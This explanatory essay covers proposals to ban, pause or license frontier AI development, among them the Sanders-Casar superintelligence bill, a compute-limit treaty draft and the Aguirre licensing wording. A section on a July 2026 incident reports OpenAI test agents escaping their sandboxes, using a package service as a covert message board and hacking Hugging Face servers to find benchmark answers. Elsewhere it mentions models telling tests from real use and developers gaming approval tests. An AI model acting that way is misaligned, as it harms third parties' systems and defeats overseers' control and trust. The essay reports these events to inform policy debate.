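# Whether banning AI development makes it responsible, and how regulation is proposed instead

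## How AI bans became a serious proposal

A ban on AI development is a law or treaty that forbids building AI systems beyond some level of capability. Most proposals target either frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, or superintelligence, which is AI that would greatly exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause. By September 2026, two members of the US Congress had put a permanent ban on superintelligence into a bill, and the heads of some leading AI companies wanted governments to help them slow down.

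Many objections to a ban concern whether it would work, but two apply even if it does. The first is that a ban does not by itself make development responsible. Stopping a company from training a model does not teach anyone to foresee the model's dangers, give the people it affects a say, or make someone answer for the harm that existing models do. The second is that a ban may preserve the current balance of power. If everyone must stop where they are, the companies and states that are ahead on that day may stay ahead. Supporters of a ban have answers to both objections, and much depends on exactly what the law forbids and at which stage of a model's development it applies.

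### How developers build a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces from what a user types in. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights a little. Developers choose the data and the method, but they find out what the finished model can do largely by trying it, which is one reason AI is hard to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages, and a law could apply at any of them.

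Developers need chips and data before they can train an AI system. The main training run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. This computing power is usually called "compute", a term that sometimes also means the number of calculations performed. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can gather that much hardware, so compute is an obvious target for regulation. A government can restrict chip sales, stop the construction of data centers, or set a compute threshold, a rule that applies once a training run uses more than a stated number of calculations. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt new AI data centers until national safeguards exist. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez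 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would also forbid exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without similar safeguards. Regulating data would give governments less control, though a law could still require developers to filter out dangerous knowledge before training begins.

Pre-training produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This stage needs less compute and more human labour than pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger training runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A threshold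 that counts only the calculations in pre-training therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

Distillation is another way capabilities could spread despite a ban. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and this can reproduce much of the teacher's ability at a small fraction of the cost. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it helps developers who are behind catch up, which affects who would gain from a freeze on frontier development.

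Next, the developer tests the model, builds it into a product with filters and tools, and releases it. A government can require tests or its own approval at this stage. However, test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Release also doesn't clearly mark when a model is first put to work, since a company can use it internally for months, where outsiders see little of it.

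How a model is released matters at least as much as when. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse, fix faults and withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Researchers can then examine the model closely, and people who could never afford to train one can adapt it, for example to a minority language. But users can also strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. As of late 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A ban on new training would leave the downloaded copies in circulation.

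### From a pause to a prohibition

The first proposal to draw wide attention was much narrower than a ban. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

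The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, said that the call implied no ban on AI research in general or on the use of systems already on the market. Many people had taken the letter for a demand to stop AI research. The signatories wanted time for laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols and submit to independent audits, and for governments to set up regulators, track large pools of compute and make developers liable for harm. So even this early text treats the pause as separate from responsible conduct, and as a way to make time for it.

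The companies did not pause for the six months requested, and Musk himself now leads an AI company, xAI. Governments responded with diplomacy. In November 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the years that followed, companies published frameworks describing how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies issued or updated these frameworks in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management in the industry as still largely voluntary.

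In the autumn of 2025 the same institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its earlier proposal had a time limit, but this prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, covered it in its newsletter. The signatories included five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. The policy analyst Dean Ball and other critics replied that the statement didn't explain how anyone would carry out such a moratorium. They were right about that, but its defenders thought it was worth showing agreement first, to spur people to work out the details.

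### The other "AI moratorium"

In American newspapers of 2025, "AI moratorium" also refers to a different proposal, which would have stopped states from regulating AI and left companies free to continue developing it.

In May 2025 Congress began debating a clause in a large budget bill that would have barred states from enacting or enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. O'Donoghue (2025) set out both sides' arguments in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* while the Senate was still revising the text. Supporters argued that complying with differing state rules was costly and would cause the United States to fall behind China. O'Donoghue agreed that compliance was costly, especially for startups, but knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once.

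Her main complaint was that the clause set no federal standard to replace the state laws it would override. Congress normally sets one when it overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. Under a Senate version, states that kept regulating AI could lose money from a $42 billion broadband program. Attorneys general from 40 states publicly opposed the clause, as did some conservative Republicans.

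The clause did not become law, but lawmakers have kept proposing the idea. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a renewed Republican attempt that November. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed a milder version as part of a wider federal framework (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A moratorium of this kind is also a sort of ban, but it restrains legislators, so someone who "supports an AI moratorium" may want either to halt AI development or to stop states from regulating it.

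### The July 2026 incident

The case for stopping AI development rested mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI lost track of some of its own systems.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. It ran them as agents, which are models equipped to plan and use computer tools with little supervision. The agents ran inside sandboxes, isolated virtual machines that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they got out through a service for installing software packages, and used the same service as a message board to share what they found. Many were stuck, and nearly all the tasks mentioned on the message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. So the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. From 10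 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company conceded its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", but the cheating did not raise their scores.

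Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers saw the episode as the first real loss of control over an AI system, but noted that the immediate consequences were limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control. The episode does not meet it, because OpenAI shut the agents down. Ordinary carelessness also played a part. Some staff had noticed odd behaviour in late May, and OpenAI had not switched on its software for monitoring its models' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. An opponent of bans can reasonably argue that better rules would have prevented all this. Blaming one careless firm is harder, since Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks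 that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The timing may matter more to lawmakers than the damage. In June President Donald Trump had signed an order creating a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release. That vetting would not have covered the model that did most of the hacking, because it was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

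### September 2026 and the main camps

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded within days by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. By mid-September, lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. That month, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence.

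AI bans had become serious proposals in the sense that legislators drafted them and companies felt obliged to respond, but they were still unlikely to pass. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on far smaller measures. After the November midterms favored the Democrats, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard was possible but expected the patchwork of state laws to survive.

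The positions in the argument are by now fairly settled:

- Those who want a ban think that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to believe people could control it.
- Those who want a temporary pause would halt the most advanced work until a date passes or safety rules are ready.
- Those who want licensing or testing would let development go on, provided that an authority examines or approves the most capable systems.
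- Those who want the companies to slow down together, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among them, would keep building at a pace that safety work can match.
- Those who oppose all of these expect restrictions to cost more than they prevent, or trust developers to manage the risks themselves.

Real people and bills fit these descriptions loosely. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, which is a narrower position than opposing every rule. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight but signed the June order. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system.

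## Bans, pauses and licences told apart

The bill from Sanders and Casar contains a ban, a pause and a licensing system, and an argument against one of these may not apply to the others. A ban, or prohibition, forbids an activity and has no end date. A conditional ban ends when stated conditions are met. A moratorium, or pause, is temporary and ends on a set date, after a certain event or when somebody decides to end it. Licensing forbids an activity to anyone without an authority's prior approval. A slowdown lets development continue, but more slowly than it could.

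The names are a poor guide to what a particular text would do. The data center bill of March 2026 calls itself a moratorium and could last forever. Five questions are more reliable:

- What does the rule forbid? It could be research, training, release or use, or an input such as chips or data centers.
- Where is the line? It can depend on what a model is able to do, on how much compute went into it, or on what the developer is trying to build.
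- How long does the rule last?
- Who can lift it? This could be a legislature, an agency, the parties to a treaty or, under a voluntary pledge, the company itself.
- Who bears the burden of proof? Either the developer must show that a system is safe, or the state must show that it is dangerous.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in AI. If no one can prove that a training run is safe or that it is dangerous, it goes ahead when the state has to prove danger but not when the developer has to prove safety.

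### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold. Scientists would have to agree broadly that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in". The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that equalled a good engineer, or beat most people at most things, would therefore still be legal.

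Nobody can see this line in advance, because developers learn what a model can do after they have trained it. A law against developing superintelligence would therefore have to prohibit projects based on their stated aim, or stop them at some earlier point that an inspector can measure. The statement leaves that choice open, along with who decides when scientists agree and whether public buy-in means a vote, a treaty or consistently favourable polls. A public appeal doesn't need the precision of a statute, but these gaps make it hard to tell how much its signatories agree on.

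People who think that crossing the threshold into dangerous AI even once could be fatal don't believe we can wait to find out where it is. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", meaning an incident frightening enough to change minds. A rule that has to work before a dangerous system exists must measure something other than the system itself.

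### Limits on compute, chips and research

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposed measuring compute. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes a draft treaty. It starts from a book published the same year, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence will lead to human extinction if anyone builds it with techniques like today's. The researchers think governments would need a plan even if the chance of extinction were only 10%. They propose postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have developed proper safeguards.

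The draft would outlaw training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. The upper limit is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023 (about 2 × 10²⁵ operations). Companies could keep offering their existing models. A separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training would keep developers from making an existing model much stronger that way.

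A limit on operations is useful only if someone can count them. The draft therefore requires owners to keep AI chips in monitored facilities whenever a cluster exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The threshold is low enough that a cluster below it trains slowly. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so sixteen would need about eighteen days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the main limit in secret would take many more chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide.

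The draft would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is its most intrusive part, because it restricts what scientists may study and publish, but without it, better methods would make the compute limit less effective. If such methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after a little more than three years a run just under the limit would achieve what now takes ten times the limit. The institute's researchers accept that progress in methods could weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

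The treaty and the statement share little beyond their purpose. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations without judging the model's intelligence. However, the limit also covers large models that pose no threat, unless the rule exempts them. A developer cannot qualify for a run above the limit, because there is no one to whom it could apply.

### A moratorium that needs another law to end it

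The data center bill would restrict data center projects, not models. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the main clause, which would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects". The bill has been with the Senate's commerce committee since March 2026, according to the U.S. Senate (2026), and its official title mentions only construction. If "upgrading" covers putting new chips in an old building, companies could hardly add compute anywhere in the country; otherwise, they could keep improving the sites they have.

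Under the clause, the halt lasts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that ensures Americans' safety and prosperity and expressly ends the moratorium. In practice, only the requirement to end it expressly has legal force. Even a highly protective law would leave the moratorium in place if it didn't expressly end it, and a weak law could lift it because no court or agency has to certify that the public is safe.

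The moratorium's aims are also unusually wide. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) lists among its findings Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The law that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want would protect workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. The moratorium would give companies that want to build data centers a reason to support such a law. A company can lobby for it, but can't earn an exemption from the moratorium, however safe its own models are.

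### What the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the models themselves. Its sponsors announced it on 3 September 2026 with two documents that described the ban's scope slightly differently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, described a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and those that someone could easily modify to do so.

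The text they introduced on 23 September has the narrower test. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press account in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also uses "exceeds", so equalling human performance is no longer enough. The definition is still much broader than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform all humans by a wide margin at essentially everything.

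The ban on superintelligence is permanent. A second ban, on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", has had less attention and may matter more. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the introduced text defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

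The pause has a different threshold, covering what the bill calls advanced AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. As Stan reports, it would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. No end date is given, so the pause's length would depend largely on the president, who nominates department heads, and on the Senate, which confirms them. A president could shorten the pause by rushing through a few weak rules, or prolong it by taking years to hire staff.

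Stan reports that licensing would require developers and sellers of advanced AI to hold a departmental charter. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer, though how hard it is to meet depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

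Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means the state dissolves them. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk. This standard fits AI development awkwardly, because an engineer who suspects that the next model might speed up AI research, and trains it to find out, could be committing a crime if the suspicion turns out to be right.

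Sanders and Casar present their bill as holding companies to promises they have already made. Their press release quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying they would stop development if it advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe, and Anthropic as making a similar commitment in 2023. Those pledges left each company to decide when that condition had been met, whereas the bill would give the decision to the government.

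### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

On 3 September, the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term is loosely defined but usually means AI that can equal people across most intellectual work. That day's summary proposed to ban systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so by Brockman's description, the ban could have covered Astra.

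The introduced text is more favourable to Astra, because a system that equals people does not beat them. But it is unclear which people a system would have to beat. Current models outdo the average adult at many written tasks and lose to the best specialists at some of them. A court would also have to define a domain before it could decide what counts as "most" of them. The answer might depend on whether it counted every school subject and profession or everyday skills such as noticing what is happening in a room. Both OpenAI and the government would have plenty of arguments. The test for destroying or disempowering humanity does not settle the case either, since nobody has shown that Astra could do so.

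The precursor traits would probably cover today's models. Del Schlangen points out in Reason that the sponsors said in their September press release that today's models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Schlangen also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

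A defence lawyer could reply that a press release is not a statute, and that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, while people still direct much of the work. That might show that Astra lacks the first trait. But one trait is enough, and the reply wouldn't help with hacking, because OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers two months earlier. So Astra would very likely be illegal, and the difference between "match" and "exceed", which much of the early argument was about, would hardly affect the result.

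The ban on possession makes this more drastic. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish OpenAI for training Astra before the law existed, but keeping the weights afterwards is a new act that could be punished. The ban applies to any person, so it could also cover someone who had downloaded a strong open-weight model. The summary describes a department that would supervise removing dangerous capabilities and destroying superintelligence.

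This reach may be partly intended, though Schlangen treats it as a flaw. Sanders said in September that the bill would immediately pause increasingly powerful AI. Casar wants to ban systems that are already too powerful to control, though he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, Fortune reports. Still, most people know the bill as a ban on superintelligence, and in its first week as law it would apply mainly to products that millions of them use, which could surprise voters who support such a ban.

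In an interview released on 11 November, Casar later proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought some Republicans might support it. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which according to Schlangen uses the term once and never defines it. A ban would need to distinguish a model that redesigns its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a bug in the training program, and many cases fall between the two.

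### Marcus's objection and Aguirre's wording

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, in effect accepts two of the main parts of the Sanders-Casar bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says that the United States certainly needs an AI agency and may need a pause, perhaps of several years. But he objects to "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI", which he thinks is too broad and sure to leave the country behind.

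Marcus wrote on 3 September, before the full text was out, and parts of his complaint describe the bill more accurately than others. The summary he was answering describes a ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. It does not mention research as such, though AI research and development are hard to separate because researchers learn by building. "Unilateral" is fair in that the bill would bind Americans from the start, whether or not anyone joined them, but it would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Earlier in the year, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries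 were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in its announcement of the data center bill.

Marcus describes the ban as permanent because only an act of Congress could undo it, but the same is true of the data center moratorium and of any federal statute without an expiry date. A permanent ban differs in that developers can't meet any condition to have it lifted. A company that solved the problem of controlling superintelligence would be no closer to being allowed to build it, so it would have less reason to work on the problem. Supporters of the ban can answer that the bill still gives companies a reason to make advanced AI safe, because they would need approval to release it, but that reason doesn't apply to systems under the permanent ban.

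Marcus also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and Astra supports this. He adds that it focuses on hypothetical future risks and ignores current ones. The second criticism is less convincing now that the bill as introduced lists hacking and deception, which are problems with present models, but the bill's definitions have little to do with harms such as discrimination or invasions of privacy.

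Marcus recommends modelling a revised bill on wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue to build narrow AI tools, as well as systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. They could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a competent independent authority, with "high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight are sufficient. Alignment here means that a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

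Aguirre's line depends on a combination of qualities. A brilliant chess program or protein model is intelligent but narrow, so it could still be allowed. The wording is less clear about models at today's level, which are neither well below the frontier nor above it. If "greater" means greater than the systems that may freely continue, even another model like Astra would need approval. "Current frontier" is also ambiguous. If it means the frontier on the date of the law, the range of systems allowed without approval would never grow, but if the frontier moves with each approved system, other developers could gradually build more advanced systems without approval.

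### One training run under each rule

A hypothetical American company plans to train its next model on 30,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run will use about 10²⁶ operations. The company expects the model to be better at software and more autonomous than its last one, but nobody there would call it superintelligence. Staff will use it for some months before customers get it. The company also wants to finish a new data center in time for the model after that.

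| Rule | Can the training start? | Can staff use the finished model? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, if it were law | Yes, unless the run counts as a step in developing superintelligence | Yes, on the same reading | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Data center moratorium | Yes, in existing buildings, but work on the new data center stops | Yes | An act of Congress that expressly ends the moratorium |
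| Sanders-Casar bill, during the pause | No | There is no model to use | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders-Casar bill, after the pause | Yes, with a charter and a plan submitted in advance | Only if it has no precursor trait | Removing the trait |
| Draft international agreement | No | There is no model to use | The parties changing the limits or ending the agreement |
| Aguirre's wording | No, until the company has demonstrated control | Yes, within what the authority accepted | Evidence that satisfies the authority |

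At this speed, the run would pass the draft agreement's limit in about a day and the bill's 10²⁵ threshold on the tenth day. A smaller developer with 300 chips would need more than three months to reach the agreement's limit and nearly three years to reach the bill's threshold.

Suppose that the pause is over, the department has approved the plan, and on day 60 a test shows that the half-trained model can already do most of the work of an AI researcher. The company now possesses a system with a precursor trait. It can stop training and delete the model, or try to remove the ability. But AI research consists largely of programming, so it is hard to see how anyone could remove that ability and still have a model that customers would pay to write software. The approved plan might help to show that the company was not reckless in starting, but it would do less to show that continuing was not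 reckless.

A rule that required approval only before public release would not cover the months of internal use. It would have missed the internal model behind most of the July hacking, as would the vetting in Trump's June order. Aguirre's wording and the draft agreement both apply before a model exists. The Sanders-Casar bill covers internal use through its list of traits, which is a reason to keep some such list even if the present one is too broad.

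### Is a conditional ban just a strict licence?

Aguirre's wording and the Statement on Superintelligence can look like the same rule. Both forbid building the most powerful systems until there is good reason to think someone can control them, and both put the burden of proof on those who want to build. If they were the same, supporters of a ban and supporters of licensing would be disagreeing mostly about words.

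A licensing requirement might work as a ban for the next few years if the standard is "high assurance". Tests before release are an unreliable guide to real use, so an honest authority applying that standard might have to refuse every application for a system well beyond today's. A lenient authority could ask for a few test results and approve nearly everything. We therefore learn little from someone's support for licensing unless they also say what an applicant would have to show.

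The rules differ in what a company must do once it believes that it has met the standard. Under Aguirre's wording, it takes its evidence to the authority, and a fairly small group of officials and experts can approve that system from that developer. Under the statement, there is no authority to apply to, so the company would have to convince scientists generally and then the public, and no amount of good work on its own model would guarantee either.

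Which of these is safer depends on what one expects to go wrong. A single authority is much easier to pressure than an entire scientific field. The authority's staff may hope to work in the industry later, a president may replace its leaders, and a company can usually challenge an unfavourable decision in court. But a field has no procedure for reaching a verdict, and if a few stubborn experts are enough to rule out a consensus, the condition may never be met. The statement would then be a permanent ban in practice, and Marcus's objection would apply to it too.

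Marcus likes the incentive in Aguirre's version because it would give companies a reason to meet a high standard. But companies would also gain from evidence that only looks convincing. With a great deal of money depending on approval, a developer might tune a model to pass the authority's tests, or commission studies until some produced favourable results. A capable authority would expect this and run its own tests, but it might well struggle to keep up with companies that know far more about their models.

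Aguirre's wording does not include the statement's other condition, public buy-in. Someone could be convinced that superintelligence was controllable and still not want it, because of its effect on work or who would be giving it orders. The statement lets a majority refuse on those grounds. An authority charged with judging only alignment, control and oversight would have no grounds to refuse a well-controlled system that most people opposed, unless the legislature gave it wider powers.

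A conditional ban can be looser than a licensing system. Once its conditions are met, the ban ends for every developer, including those who have ignored the methods that persuaded the scientists, whereas a licensing system would still examine each developer. The Sanders-Casar bill addresses this for advanced AI by replacing the pause with charters when it ends, but the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open what would happen after its prohibition lifted.

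## The argument that a ban does not make development responsible

People who object that a ban doesn't make AI development responsible usually mean, roughly, that the ban itself doesn't change how companies work. If a prohibition on superintelligence were lifted tomorrow, the companies would resume work with the same staff and competitors, and probably the same habits, unless something else had changed those habits in the meantime. Whether the objection is right depends on what "responsible" means, which the people who make it rarely explain.

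### Two meanings of "responsible"

In 2013 the science policy scholars Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework that gives responsible innovation four dimensions. Anticipation means thinking through what a technology might do, including things nobody intends. Inclusion means deliberating with the people it will affect. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and remembering that other people may see the issue differently. Responsiveness means building the other three into the work so that what people learn can change its course. For example, an AI company is anticipating when it asks what criminals would do with a model that is good at hacking, and being reflexive when it asks why it assumed the model should have that skill.

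René von Schomberg, who worked on research policy at the European Commission, gave another influential definition the same year. His definition, restated in the *International handbook on responsible innovation* (von Schomberg and Hankins, 2019), describes a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other" to make the process and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg also wanted people to assess new technologies for more than their expected market benefits and risks. A company could build a chatbot that never harmed anyone and still fail this standard if nobody outside the company had a say in whether to build it.

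AI developers often use "responsible" in a narrower, engineering sense, to mean that they measure a model's risks and keep them below a limit. In an example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company or regulator picks a "tripwire capability", such as the ability to pass on expertise in weapons of mass destruction. If a model has that capability, its developer must add safeguards, while developers of harmless models avoid the expense. The safeguards have to include protecting the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the other safeguards. Several companies have adopted rules of this kind, which are often called "responsible scaling policies", or RSPs, after Anthropic's. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of these policies, describes them as pauses that take effect only when a model has dangerous capabilities.

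Whether a ban makes AI development responsible depends on what "responsible" means. If it means keeping risk under a set limit, as in engineering, an effective ban succeeds completely for the systems it covers, because a model that nobody builds poses no risk. If it also means consulting the public and examining assumptions, a ban might achieve very little, since a government can stop a company without anyone doing either. Under both meanings, a ban on new models leaves open who is accountable for harm from existing ones.

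### The argument step by step

Someone who has the wider sense in mind can argue as follows:

1. Responsibility is a quality of how people develop a technology.
2. A ban removes or suspends an activity and does nothing else.
3. So a ban does not improve how people conduct the work that stays legal, the work that continues elsewhere, or the work that resumes when the ban ends.
4. Therefore a ban does not make development responsible.

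Even if a ban does not make development responsible, it may still be worth having, just as a law against drunk driving is worth having although it does nothing about worn brakes. The argument counts against a ban only with a further claim, either that the ban gets in the way of responsible conduct or that politicians will pass it and consider the problem solved. Both claims are plausible, but neither follows from the argument's four steps.

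### When not building is the responsible choice

The 2013 framework covers the decision whether to develop something at all, even though the claim that responsibility is about how people develop it seems to leave that decision out. Responsiveness would mean little if people could change anything about a project except whether it went ahead. Stilgoe and his colleagues tried the framework on SPICE, a British geoengineering project whose researchers ended up cancelling their outdoor test.

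Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, makes this argument in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Opponents of restraint can deny that AI could ever kill or disempower humanity. But if they accept that it realistically could, and that in some of those cases only a substantial slowdown would prevent it, Carlsmith thinks their position for those cases amounts to "our plan is to die". It would be odd to call a developer responsible because it followed excellent procedures on the way to that outcome.

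Still, a ban can be a responsible act by a society without making the companies it binds any more responsible. A company that stops because the law requires it to hasn't shown any responsibility of its own. Any credit belongs to whoever passed the law, and depends on how they did it. A legislature that studied the dangers and heard from the people affected before prohibiting the work would have done the anticipating and including on everyone's behalf, while one that passed the same text in a panic over news coverage would not.

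Some supporters of stopping AI development don't think the quality of the procedure matters much at this point. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than taking care not to stop too much, and that the risk of never starting again is low. She compares people who worry about that risk to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), on the same forum, holds almost exactly the view Grace finds baffling. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that the present may be the best chance to build it. Grace's comparison is persuasive only to those who already think AI is an immediate danger, but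 she is surely right that people rarely forget about a technology they badly want.

### What a ban can make people do

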